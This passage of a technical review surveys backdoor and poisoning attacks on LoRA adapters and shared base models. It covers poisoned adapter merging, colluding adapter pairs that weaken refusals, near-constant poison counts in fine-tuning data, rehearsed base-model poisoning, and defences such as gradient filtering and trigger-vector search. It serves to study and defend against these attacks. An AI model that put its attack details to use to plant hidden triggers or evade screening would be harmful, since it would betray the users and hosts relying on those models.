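|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, commonsense | 87.5 | 84.8 | 95.8% |
| Llama, medicine | 65.0 | 62.7 | 98.0% |
| Llama, programming | 43.7 | 34.9 | 99.6% |
| Mistral, commonsense | 86.2 | 84.4 | 83.0% |
| Mistral, medicine | 60.0 | 53.3 | 98.7% |
| Mistral, programming | 34.3 | 19.7 | 98.5% |

The Llama prompts contained one of three triggers and the Mistral prompts contained all three at once, so the two models' success rates aren't directly comparable. The researchers ran each experiment once, although the table averages over several layouts and backdoors.

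Liu and colleagues argue that people will download a stranger's adapter if it improves their own model, which holds only if the improvement survives the merge. In commonsense reasoning it mostly does. Llama scores 70.4 with no adapter, and the merged adapters keep about 14 of the 17 points that the clean ones add. In programming, Llama loses a fifth of its score and Mistral over two-fifths, which a customer who compared adapters might well notice.

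The argument explains why somebody would try a stranger's adapter, but not why they would choose the infected copy over the clean original, which is still online and usually scores a little higher. The attacker has to get people to choose the copy, and no experiment here measured whether they would.

Backdoors survived merging better when the replies in their training data varied. In one comparison, where the backdoor and task adapters changed the same matrices, a backdoor trained on a single fixed insult succeeded less than 1% of the time after merging, compared with 28% for one trained on varied insults. Varied wording made a backdoor weaker in Dong and colleagues' work with ChatGLM2, but there the model had to reproduce the name of one invented drug exactly, while an insult can take many forms. Distorting a model's weights may also do less damage to a general attitude it has learned than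 to a sentence it has memorised.

### FUSION and the case against it

Dong and colleagues had already published a merging attack, called FUSION, alongside POLISHED. It is meant for an attacker who has an adapter with the skill customers want but no dataset for that skill. The attacker uses an unrelated set of general instructions to train an "over-poisoned" adapter, which learns to produce the payload at the expense of the rest of the reply. By itself, this adapter might produce the payload even without the trigger. Merging it with the existing clean adapter is supposed to reduce that tendency while still producing the payload when the trigger is present.

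When there were 30% as many poisoned examples as clean ones, FUSION produced a phishing link in 80% to 100% of replies to triggered questions. That range covers three sizes of LLaMA, each merged with four sets of publicly available updates (Guanaco, Vicuna, Alpaca and LongForm). An ordinary poisoned adapter, not prepared for merging, succeeded less than 3% of the time on the smallest LLaMA when merged in the same way. FUSION also gave the best result in the command-line experiment but failed in the email experiment.

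Liu and colleagues say that the instructions used to train the backdoor are not really unrelated to the adapters it was merged with, that the paper never measures a specialised skill, and that it considers only one adapter layout and only phishing-like attacks on shell commands and email.

The first is correct. All four sets of updates are for general instruction-following, and the instructions came from OASST1, the dataset used to train Guanaco. Dong and colleagues trained medical adapters but never tried FUSION on one. The second is also fair, though they made more checks than it suggests. They used a general knowledge exam, tests of truthfulness, and ratings by GPT-4 and by thirty people, among other checks, and most showed little or no damage. None of these would show whether an adapter had lost a specialised skill. The third is partly wrong, because the main FUSION experiments put the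 link into ordinary answers to general questions and involve neither shell commands nor email.

Liu and colleagues also ran their own version of FUSION and concluded that it can't reliably preserve both the skill and the backdoor. On Llama's commonsense tests it averaged 80.9, four points below their feed-forward method. Almost all of that gap comes from adapters that change only the query and key matrices, mainly because FUSION's score fell to 11 with the backdoor that makes the model refuse. This query-and-key layout isn't among the four most common on Hugging Face for any of the base models they surveyed. Across the other four layouts they tested, the average gap is about one point.

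Other results support Liu and colleagues better. When the adapter's job was to imitate Sheldon Cooper, a television character, FUSION cut its score from 26.8 to 6.1, while the feed-forward merge scored 26.2. On Qwen, FUSION scored 38 in programming and a variant of Liu and colleagues' method scored 53, although the two tied in medicine. On Mistral, FUSION beat the same variant in programming by nearly four points, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. FUSION therefore seems less dependable across tasks, but neither method did better in every test.

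### Merging without the training data

*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called CBA. The attacker has somebody else's adapter, its settings and a description of its task, but none of its training data. To replace that data, the attacker uses another language model to write suitable requests and records the adapter's answers. This gave between 330 and 1,520 examples for each of the four main adapters tested. The attacker then trains a heavily poisoned adapter on these examples and merges it with the original.

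A rank-16 update passes each input through sixteen numbers, some of which matter more to the original task than others. CBA estimates their importance and gives the original adapter more weight where they matter most. Chen and colleagues compared CBA with plain averaging at three strengths of poison. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, followed in brackets by the rate at which the payload appeared without the trigger.

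| Adapter | Averaging, low | Averaging, medium | Averaging, high | CBA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety classifier | 15.5% (4.7%) | 39.2% (4.7%) | 83.1% (9.5%) | 82.4% (6.8%) |
| General chatbot | 12.7% (7.6%) | 52.3% (17.8%) | 79.7% (41.6%) | 78.2% (34.5%) |
| Personal-data remover | 28.8% (2.2%) | 56.7% (13.5%) | 77.0% (31.9%) | 76.6% (18.2%) |
| Medical adviser | 27.7% (10.3%) | 48.4% (21.6%) | 67.6% (39.9%) | 67.1% (33.8%) |

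The first three columns show that the trade-off from the payment example also occurs in real adapters. The more weight the poisoned adapter gets, the more often the backdoor works, and the more often it goes off by accident. CBA has about the same success rate as strong averaging, with 15% to 43% fewer false alarms. The 50% to 70% reduction claimed in the paper is relative to other attacks.

Task performance was slightly higher than the clean adapter's in two of the four cases and less than 1.5 points lower in the other two. But for the chatbot and the medical adviser, the payload appeared on a third of the untriggered test inputs, so it was not well hidden.

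Chen and colleagues also tested FUSION, and it failed in the opposite way from Liu and colleagues' tests. It kept most of the task performance but lost much of the backdoor, which succeeded 64% of the time on the chatbot and 55%, 31% and 21% of the time on the three specialised adapters. Chen and colleagues describe their version as simply adding a poisoned adapter to a clean one, so it may lack the special training that Dong and colleagues relied on. Even so, the low success rates on the specialised adapters fit the criticism that FUSION's original tests were too easy.

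### When the victim does the merging

In FUSION and CBA, the attacker merges the adapters and can test the result before publishing it. *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who publishes one model and waits for a victim to merge it with others. This attacker has the shared pretrained model and a dataset for one task, but doesn't know which other models the victim will use or how they will be combined. The experiments use image classifiers, and the backdoor makes them mislabel any picture that carries a trigger.

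The victim merges six models, so simple averaging reduces the attacker's update to a sixth of its strength. An earlier attack called BadMerging still succeeded about 98% of the time with one common merging method when the attacker used full fine-tuning. With rank-8 LoRA, the rate fell to 57%, or 35% when the target was a task other than the attacker's own. LoRA moved the model's weights much less, a distance of about 5 compared with 129 for full fine-tuning.

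Yin and colleagues compensate by amplifying the difference between a poisoned model and a clean one before publishing. In the payment example, the backdoor needs 9 points but contributes only 2, a sixth of its original 12. Making its update five times larger would raise its contribution to 10. Their attack, LoBAM, succeeded at least 94% of the time with three merging methods, and between 71% and 90% of the time with a fourth, which learns a separate weight for each model. LoBAM's success rate remained above 92% when eight models were merged instead of six.

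So averaging a suspicious adapter with several clean ones doesn't reliably neutralise it. It is unclear how well the numbers carry over to language models, where a backdoor's payload can be much longer than a label.

### Adapters that are unsafe only together

The last case has no trigger in the prompt. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) shows that two adapters can each look safe alone but weaken a model's refusals when loaded together. One adapter imitates Shakespeare's style and the other does mathematics. On Llama, where Ding tested these skills separately, each adapter improved its advertised skill.

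Ding tested the pair on three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Chang and colleagues used, the models never gave a harmful answer with either adapter alone. With both, 80% to 91% of answers were harmful according to one automatic judge, and 98% to 100% according to another. Ding had used other AdvBench requests in training, so HarmBench, a separate collection, is a better test of how far the effect extends. There, the stricter judge rated at most 11% of answers harmful with one adapter and 48% to 69% with both. Scores on a general knowledge exam hardly changed, and the models didn't refuse more harmless requests.

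The effect depended on which adapters were paired. On Llama, Ding combined each adapter with an unrelated programming adapter, and the rate of harmful answers stayed at or below 16%. The programming adapter alone had raised that rate from about 6% to 16%, so ordinary adapters can slightly weaken refusals even when no one intends it.

This behaviour depends on which adapters are in use and, unlike a triggered backdoor, needs no special words in the prompt. Once both are loaded, the model is unsafe for every user and every harmful request, and the attacker doesn't need to send it anything. The customer activates the behaviour by loading both adapters, perhaps because the publisher's description recommended using them together.

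This is a problem for any service that approves adapters one at a time and then lets customers combine them. The 1,909 adapters that Liu and colleagues counted for Llama-2-7B make about 1.8 million possible pairs, and Ding argues that nobody could test every combination in a large collection. A host could instead test each combination when a customer first asks for it. An ordinary set of harmful requests should reveal the problem, because there is no secret phrase to guess.

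### What this means for a host that runs one adapter per request

FUSION, CBA and both versions of LoRATK can produce a single adapter. A host that applies one adapter to each request would run it like any other, so these results apply even if the host does not merge adapters. Rank limits are unlikely to prevent this, because CBA keeps the original adapter's rank and layout, and two rank-16 adapters merged exactly still fit the limit of 32 at Cloudflare and Sail Research.

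LoBAM, Ding's pairs and the first LoRATK paper's test with a second adapter all need someone to combine adapters after the attacker has published one. This can't happen between tenants on a host that keeps their adapters separate, but it can happen if a customer merges several downloaded adapters and uploads the result. The host then sees only one file. This makes Ding's pair easier for the host to detect, since the uploaded adapter is already unsafe and a normal refusal test should catch it, but the same test would miss a triggered backdoor in that file.

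Systems such as SALT also combine adapters, though less obviously. They split each adapter into a shared part and a private part and add the two updates on every request. Testing either part alone doesn't establish that the sum is safe, so the operator would need to test the combination that customers use. Nobody in these studies tried an attack on such a system.

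## Experiments in which the attacker supplies only training data

A data contributor can influence the adapter only by adding examples to an honest customer's training set. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, 25 poisoned examples among 546 clean ones were enough to implant a backdoor, but many companies train on far more data. Collecting more clean data is a defence if the attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the dataset, but not if they need a fixed number of examples.

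### Fine-tuning Llama and GPT-3.5

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples and varied how many were poisoned. Each poisoned example contained a harmful question, a three-word Latin trigger and an answer that complied. For each one, the dataset also included a harmful question without the trigger, answered with a refusal. A real attacker might have to supply the refusals too, which would double the number of examples, but the refusals would probably look helpful to the customer.

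The number of poisoned examples almost entirely determined the attack success rate, even when the dataset grew a hundredfold. Souly and colleagues summarise the results with a fitted curve:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−q), where q = 0.86^β

*n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, *q* shrinks towards zero and *n* stops affecting the result. With 20 poisoned examples, the curve gives 61% for the smallest dataset, 55% for the middle one and 49% for the largest. With 50, it gives about 86% for all three. The curve is only a rough guide. It can never exceed 86%, but one model trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests.

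The poisoned model refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar but incorrect trigger. It scored 75% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 95% for the original Llama. A model fine-tuned without poison scored only 50%, so the drop would not lead a customer to suspect poisoning.

Souly and colleagues don't state whether the Llama runs used LoRA or full fine-tuning. One hint of full fine-tuning is their suggestion that GPT-3.5 may have needed more poison if OpenAI used "a different fine-tuning method like LoRA". The Llama results alone therefore can't establish that a constant number of examples is enough to poison an adapter.

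The experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo are closer to the hosted arrangement, because OpenAI did the training through its public API. OpenAI doesn't publish its method, but Souly and colleagues think it very likely changes only a small set of parameters. They repeated the harmful-request attack, whose success again depended little on dataset size, and also trained the model to answer in German when the trigger was present. At dataset sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the German backdoor's success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The fitted curve passes 80% at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, which is another reason not to rely on the curves for exact thresholds. Most of the figures for the largest dataset come from a single run.

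*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found a similar pattern with a different attack. The attack's success levelled off beyond about 50 poisoned examples, largely regardless of dataset size (1,000 or 10,000 examples) and model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters).

Souly and colleagues also poisoned pretraining, the initial training that produces a base model. They found that 250 poisoned documents could make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters write gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest models had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

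### Why the count matters more than the percentage

Souly and colleagues trained Llama for a single pass through the data in batches of 32, so each poisoned example supplied one thirty-second of the gradient for one step, whatever the size of the dataset. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds about 3,100 steps of clean training. Few of those steps weaken the backdoor, because the added examples don't contain the trigger and so don't teach the model to ignore it.

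The table applies this to the German backdoor with 90 poisoned examples. The last column is the chance that someone who reads 100 random examples will see at least one poisoned one.

| Dataset size | Share poisoned | Attack success rate | Examples needed if 9% were necessary | Chance of seeing one in 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 9% | Over 80% | 90 | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | Over 80% | 900 | 60% |
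| 100,000 | 0.09% | Over 80% | 9,000 | 9% |

The attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not on their percentage of the dataset. Ninety are enough even in the largest dataset, where a 9% share would be 9,000. Spot checks are much less likely to find the 90 there because they make up a smaller percentage of the data, so a large dataset helps the attacker.

The relevant count is the number of poisoned examples the model trains on, which depends on the customer. A customer who stops after a tenth of the data will have trained on about a tenth of the poisoned examples, while one who makes several passes will train on each of them several times. Using larger batches for a larger dataset should also weaken the poison, because each example then contributes less to its training step. The number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" only across dataset sizes, and it changes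 with the model, the trigger and the payload.

### Order and learning rate

A contributor usually can't choose where their examples appear in the training run. Random mixing, the normal practice, was the most effective arrangement for the attacker. When all the poisoned examples came first, the clean training that followed mostly removed the backdoor, and its success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples. When the poisoned examples came last, 100 or more worked very well, but smaller numbers didn't.

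Twenty poisoned examples could plant a backdoor at the start of training but not at the end, even though a backdoor planted at the start had to survive all the clean training that followed. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suspect that clean fine-tuning makes the behaviour harder to learn later.

Many customers use a learning rate that falls during training, which made poison at the end ineffective because the last steps were too small. The overall learning rate also made a large difference. With 1,000 examples on GPT-3.5, the German backdoor needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the lowest rate and only 20 at a rate sixteen times higher. The customer's choice of learning rate can matter more than a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data, and a contributor generally won't know which rate the customer chose. People often use higher rates for LoRA than for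 full fine-tuning, and that alone may make LoRA customers easier to poison.

### Poisoned instruction data

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The training data consisted of 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10 poisoned examples from another task. In the main experiments, that task was to write a poem from a title, and the poisoned poems included a detail chosen by the attacker, such as the word "Guatemala". Any request for this kind of poem acts as the trigger, so no secret phrase is needed.

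On average, the attacker's detail appeared in 38.8% of the finished models' poems and about 0.5% of their answers on other tasks. The paper's headline result is that 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70%, but this counts only the best of 16 versions of the attack for each model. A contributor with one attempt should expect a lower rate, although they could improve their odds by rehearsing on an open model. Using a fixed word five times in each poisoned poem instead of once raised the average success rate from 26.0% to 57.7%. Longer outputs were harder to poison. When a fixed word appeared once per example, the rate fell from 33.7% for 100-word texts to 11.4% for 1,000-word texts.

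The ten poisoned examples had more influence than their number suggests. The adapters trained for six passes, so poisoned examples appeared 60 times in each model's training. The clean data came entirely from other tasks, so the poisoned examples were 1% of the dataset but 100% of the examples of their task. A customer who already had hundreds of ordinary poems would be training the model to write poems without the detail. In that case, extra clean data probably does dilute the poison, because it includes the kind of inputs that trigger the backdoor. An attacker can avoid this problem by using a rare trigger phrase.

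Some of the models learned a general rule from the ten examples. In one version, the attacker wanted the models to write any year from a list of 56. The poisoned poems contained only seven different years, but the models used an average of 39, and 82% of the years in their output had never appeared in the poisoned poems. A customer who found those poems and blocked the seven years would miss most of the effect.

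Sun and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 43.1% for LoRA and 4.7% for full fine-tuning. This is the reverse of Liang and colleagues' finding, but Sun and colleagues trained LoRA at ten times the learning rate. They also found a simple defence: training the model to predict the instruction as well as the answer reduced the average attack success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%.

Benchmark scores are a poor way to detect poisoned training data, because a poisoned adapter can score lower than a clean one on one test and higher on another. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes nine LoRA adapters for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on reasoning data with 30 to 210 poisoned examples added. On AIME, a set of 30 competition problems, the poisoned adapters solved 7 to 11 and the clean one solved 13. But all nine did better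 than the clean one on GPQA, a set of 198 science questions.

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) describe a more worrying use of poisoned data in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, though their evidence is weak. They trained a Llama and a Qwen model to label security alerts as malicious or benign, and added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, labeled "benign", to the training data. They don't state whether they used LoRA. Both models dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test and scored 82.7% on the validation set.

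A model that called every alert benign would probably produce these figures. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 17.3% on the clean validation set and never called one of Alice's alerts benign, which suggests that it was calling everything malicious. Its scores before and after fine-tuning add up to 100%, as they would if it had switched to calling everything benign. Even after clean training, Qwen called 71% of Alice's malicious alerts benign. Without a test of how the poisoned models treat malicious alerts from other users, it is unclear whether they learned to trust Alice or to ignore alerts in general.

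### Training spread across many clients

Federated learning lets several organisations, called clients, train one adapter without pooling their data. Each client trains a copy on its own examples, and a server averages the copies and sends the average back for another round. Most research on backdoors in this setting assumes that some clients are malicious. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) instead assumes that every client is honest but some of their data came from an attacker.

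The experiments used ten clients to train rank-4 adapters on two 7-billion-parameter models. When 10% of every client's data was poisoned, the attack succeeded between 93% and nearly 100% of the time. With 2%, it succeeded more than 70% of the time. Concentrating the poison in a few clients was less effective. Poisoning 10% of one client's data (1% of all the data) gave a success rate below 1%. Poisoning 10% of the data of each of four clients (4% of all the data) gave just over 60%, less than when 2% was spread evenly across all ten. A likely reason is that a heavily poisoned client soon learns the backdoor, after which its remaining poisoned examples change little.

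The percentage of malicious clients matters more in federated training because the server averages the clients' updates. One client in ten supplies a tenth of each update, and its share halves if ten more clean clients join. In ordinary training, more clean data adds steps without changing the weight of each poisoned example. The constant-count result therefore needs a separate test before it is applied to federated training.

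Spreading the poisoned data across most clients also defeats defences that look for suspicious clients. Two of the three that Zhao, Hu and Liu tested kept the attack's success rate near zero while fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but all three failed once most clients had some. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer defence that identifies clients whose updates are too similar. It classified clients with 95.5% accuracy on average when up to four out of ten were malicious. It also relies on most clients being honest, so it isn't designed for cases where every client has bought the same poisoned dataset.

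### The data contributor and the adapter publisher

According to Li and colleagues, researchers studying fine-tuning attacks most often assume that the attacker manipulates the training data. A data contributor has much less control than an adapter publisher, but doesn't have to persuade anyone to install anything.

| | Data contributor | Adapter publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The wording and number of their own examples | The data, the training and every number in the adapter |
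| Knowledge | Often doesn't know the base model, the learning rate or the rest of the data | Knows the base model and can measure the attack success rate before release |
| Cost | Writing perhaps a hundred examples and getting the customer to accept them | Training several adapters and making one attractive enough to download |
| Chance of discovery | The customer and often the provider can read the examples before training | Nobody else sees the data, but anyone who downloads the adapter can test it |
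| Who is harmed | Users of any adapter trained on the examples | Customers who adopt the adapter, and their users |

Zhao, Hu and Liu cite earlier work that put the cost of getting poisoned data into public collections at no more than $100, so expense is unlikely to deter a malicious contributor.

A bigger problem for the attacker is not knowing the learning rate. The German backdoor needed 20 or 90 examples depending on the rate, so the attacker has to send 90 to be fairly sure of success, and 90 examples are easy to notice in a dataset of 1,000.

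An attacker who contributes poisoned training data can backdoor more adapters than one who publishes a backdoored adapter, which works with only one base model. If twenty companies train on the same public dataset, one set of poisoned examples could produce twenty backdoored adapters, possibly on different base models and with different hosts. The attack's success would vary among the companies because each would choose its own training settings.

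### Screening uploaded data

Seeing the training data helps a provider more against some kinds of poison than others. The poison in Souly and colleagues' harmful-request experiments should be fairly easy to find, because it contains openly harmful answers. But a correct answer in German or a poem that mentions Guatemala contains nothing harmful for a content filter to detect. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that screening each sample separately has limits.

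Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested an AI agent for detecting harmful fine-tuning that could examine the whole dataset. The agent audited eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, twenty times each. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of audits of harmless models, it caught the harmful ones in 23.1% of audits using the dataset alone, and in 56.2% when it could also question the model before and after training, run safety tests and write code.

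These figures are imprecise because there were only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. When the agent had every tool except the ability to run code, its detection rate was 4.2% at that threshold, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it was almost the same as with the full set of tools. A single high score for a harmless model could account for most of that difference.

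Even if the figures are right, a provider would face many false alarms. If ten out of 10,000 training jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about six and flag about a hundred honest customers. Egler and colleagues were also looking for customers who attack the provider. A contributor's poisoned examples are mixed with honest data, and the agent had more trouble detecting an attack from the dataset alone when only 1% of the examples were bad.

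*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach and filters examples by their gradients. Before training starts, it calculates the gradient that each example produces in one of the adapter's matrices, then groups examples with similar gradients. Poisoned examples tend to form their own group because they all train the model to follow the same rule. In tests with 25 clients, rank-4 adapters and 10% of the data poisoned, the method found every poisoned example in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and 99.4% and 92% of them in the other two. After the clients removed the suspicious examples, the attack success rate was zero in all 16. CUBE, an older filter, found no poisoned examples in any of them.

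The method was built for federated learning, but a single provider could use the same idea, and should find it easier because the whole dataset is in one place. It might not work when much less of the data is poisoned. Ninety examples in 100,000 are less than a hundredth of the proportion in these tests, and might not form a visible group.

The attack depends on the number of poisoned examples, so a filter's detection rate alone doesn't determine whether the customer is safe. A filter that removes 92% of the poison leaves about 7 out of 90 examples, probably too few for the German backdoor. If the contributor sends 1,000, 80 remain, which may be enough. The filter still helps because the contributor has to send about twelve times as many poisoned examples, which makes the poison easier for the customer to notice.

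## Experiments in which the base model is poisoned first

In base-model poisoning, the attacker alters the shared base model, and honest customers then train adapters on it with clean data. The attacker might be the company that released the model, someone who republished an altered copy, or an employee of the host. Filtering the customers' training data can't find the backdoor, because it was already in the base model. Full fine-tuning on clean data tends to make a model forget such a backdoor, at least partly, but an adapter service freezes the weights that contain it.

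### What an adapter can undo

A LoRA layer outputs *Wx + BAx*, and training changes only *B* and *A*. If an attacker has hidden a backdoor in *W*, training therefore overwrites none of the altered weights. The adapter can still change the model's decision if *BAx* outweighs the backdoor's effect.

Suppose the attacker in the payment example has merged the rank-one update into *W*, so the base model itself approves the triggered payment by 12 points to 9. A customer then trains an adapter with *a* = (2, 2, 1) and *b* = (0, −0.4), which lowers the approval score.

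| Input | Reject | Approve, poisoned base | Approve, with the adapter | Approve, with the adapter at half strength |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean, (2, 2, 1) | 5 | 2 | −1.6 | 0.2 |
| With the trigger, (4, 0, 1) | 9 | 12 | 8.4 | 10.2 |

The adapter stops the backdoor even though the customer's data never contained the trigger, because it lowers the approval score equally on the clean payment and the one with the trigger. At half strength, it fails to stop the backdoor. Training on clean data does little to push the adapter to full strength, since the poisoned base already rejects the clean payment by 3 points.

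*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* calls this mechanism task dominance. The alternative is to cancel the backdoor directly, which here would take *a* = (1, −1, 0) and so requires finding the pattern that the trigger produces. For a linear classifier, the paper derives how far someone would have to scale up an adapter for task dominance to work:

s* = ρ_bd ÷ (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ_base ÷ σ_adapter

The two σ values are the most that the base weights and the adapter's update can stretch any input. The backdoor's relative strength is ρ_bd, the adapter's support for the right answer on clean inputs is ρ_cl, and ρ_tr limits how much the trigger can change that support. As an illustration, take a base 50 times stronger than the adapter, with ρ_bd = 0.1, ρ_cl = 0.5 and ρ_tr = 0.1. The multiplier then has to exceed 0.1 ÷ 0.4 × 50 = 12.5, whereas a common setting is 2. (The printed assumption makes ρ_bd a minimum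 for the backdoor's strength. The result needs the actual strength, because a stronger backdoor takes a larger multiplier to overcome.)

In BERT and RoBERTa models, the adapter's σ was far below the base model's throughout the network. The attacker's choice of data probably contributed to this. One BERT model, poisoned on film reviews, scored 86% on the customer's review task before any adapter training, so the adapter had little left to learn. A rank-one adapter was enough in the payment example, so low rank isn't necessarily the obstacle.

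### Rehearsing the customer's training

An attacker can prepare the base model for the training that customers will do later. Hong and Wang (2023), in *PETA*, wrote this as one training problem inside another. With θ for the base parameters and φ for the adapter, the attacker looks for the θ that minimises

L_attack(θ, φ*(θ)), where φ*(θ) is the φ that minimises L_customer(θ, φ)

The inner problem is to train the best adapter for a given base on clean data, as an honest customer would. The outer problem is to adjust the base so that the backdoor works once that adapter is in place and ordinary inputs still get correct answers. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the adapter after every change to the base, so Hong and Wang alternated between one step on the base and one on the adapter. The attacker then discards the adapter and publishes the base.

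The experiments tested the attack on RoBERTa-base, with adapters that made up 0.5% of the parameters. The tasks were to recognise offensive posts and to sort news by topic, and the trigger was a biblical writing style. The table gives the attack success rate after the customer's training. In the first row, the base model is clean and the attacker has poisoned the customer's data instead.

| Attack | LoRA, offensive posts | LoRA, news | Bottleneck adapter, offensive posts | Bottleneck adapter, news |
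|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned training data | 86.0% | 98.9% | 78.0% | 98.8% |
| Poisoned base, no rehearsal | 81.6% | 99.6% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Poisoned base, with rehearsal (PETA) | 87.2% | 99.8% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

Accuracy on clean inputs stayed within a percentage point of an untouched model's. Rehearsal made the attack more successful on the offensive posts, but on the news task the attack was already almost perfect without it, so freezing the base seems to account for much of the attack's success.

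The attacker doesn't need to guess the customer's adapter type either. On the offensive posts, the attack succeeded 96.3% of the time when the base was rehearsed with bottleneck adapters and the customer used LoRA, compared with 87.2% when the base was rehearsed with LoRA itself. The attack also worked when the dataset changed from news articles to tweets (100% success) and from tweets to news articles (98.8%). In every test, though, the attacker knew the customer's task.

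### Adapters and full fine-tuning compared

Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, measured how well different training methods remove a backdoor from a poisoned base model. They poisoned three models on one set of film reviews, then trained them on clean examples from another, SST-2. The trigger was a rare word, a fixed sentence or a grammatical structure. One of the methods tested was P-tuning v2, which extends the soft prompt by adding trained vectors at every layer.

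| Base model | Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Soft prompt | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | Word | 78% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| BERT | Sentence | 68% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| BERT | Grammar | 68% | 79% | 91% | 81% |
| RoBERTa | Word | 14% | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | 9% | 87% | 98% | 66% |
| RoBERTa | Grammar | 58% | 71% | 81% | 66% |
| LLaMA | Word | 34% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
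| LLaMA | Sentence | 14% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| LLaMA | Grammar | 47% | 71% | 95% | not tested |

In every row, the backdoor survived adapter training better than full fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that P-tuning v2 removes more of it than smaller prompts do because it trains more parameters. The grammar figures are harder to interpret because rewriting a review can also make an unpoisoned model misclassify it, and the main results don't include the attack's success rate on such a model.

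Full fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. When the attacker had poisoned LLaMA on the customer's own dataset, the sentence backdoor still had a 99.7% success rate after full fine-tuning, compared with 14.2% in the table.

Liang and colleagues found LoRA more resistant to backdoors than full fine-tuning, but they poisoned the adapter's training data, not the base model. Their finding is compatible with LoRA removing less of a backdoor already in the base model, because a method that changes the model less may both learn less from poisoned data and remove less of an existing backdoor.

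Zhao and colleagues propose a defence that relies on the backdoor's persistence. The customer trains a second adapter on the same base, using the same reviews with random labels. The adapter can't learn anything useful from random labels, so with two possible answers its confidence on an ordinary review should be near 50%. The trigger isn't in the training data, so the base still links it to the attacker's answer, and a triggered review still gets a confident prediction. The service rejects any input on which the second adapter's confidence exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 70% worked best.

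With LoRA, this method cut the success rate of the word and sentence triggers to below 0.2% on RoBERTa and LLaMA. On BERT, those triggers still worked 8% and 18% of the time, and the grammar trigger worked 29% of the time on LLaMA and 33% on BERT. Clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points on LLaMA and by up to 6 on BERT. The method also requires a second prediction for every request. It suits tasks with a short list of answers, because a chatbot's free-form reply has no obvious equivalent of 50% confidence.

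### Backdoors that work on any task

A supplier who poisons a shared base model usually can't know what customers will use it for. In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested soft prompts on base models with backdoors designed to work without that knowledge.

The base models in these tests turn a text into a vector, and a classifier turns the vector into a label. The attacker trains the base to produce one fixed vector whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the text contains. Any classifier built on that base has to give nearly the same answer for every text containing that trigger. The attacker can't predict which answer, so they plant several triggers with very different vectors and try them on the finished service. Poisoning RoBERTa-large this way took under 70 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

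Wei and colleagues planted six triggers in each base model and tested 72 combinations of attack, model and sentence-classification task. The success rate was above 99% in 39 combinations: 20 of the 24 that used ordinary soft prompts and 19 of the 48 that used P-tuning v2. They counted an attack as successful if any of the six triggers caused a wrong answer, so the rate for a single trigger would be lower. Even so, one altered model made tasks as different as spam detection and question answering vulnerable.

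The LMSanitator defence searches for the attacker's vector instead of the trigger. It inserts trainable vectors into ordinary sentences and adjusts them until the base model's output moves far from normal and becomes almost identical for different sentences. A clean model rarely behaves this way. The search needs about 2,000 clean sentences, and it classified 960 clean and poisoned models with 92.8% accuracy. In two deliberately backdoored models from Hugging Face, it found 11 of the 12 planted vectors.

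A service can then watch for those vectors while it runs. For each input, it compares the signs of the numbers in the base's output with the signs in each suspicious vector, and treats a match of 80% or more as a trigger. Freezing the base helps the defender, because the poisoned base keeps producing nearly the same vector after the customer's training. Monitoring cut the attack success rate to below 1% in 40 of the 72 combinations, but this is a best case, because Wei and colleagues first added any planted vectors their search had missed to the suspicious ones.

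*Obliviate* (Kim, Song et al., 2024) instead builds a defence into adapter training. It strengthens benign neurons in the adapter's layers and penalises the influence of trigger words. Across three adapter designs, it reduced the success rate of this type of backdoor by 83.6%, which is further evidence that an adapter can counteract poisoned weights in a frozen base model.

### Does the backdoor survive later training?

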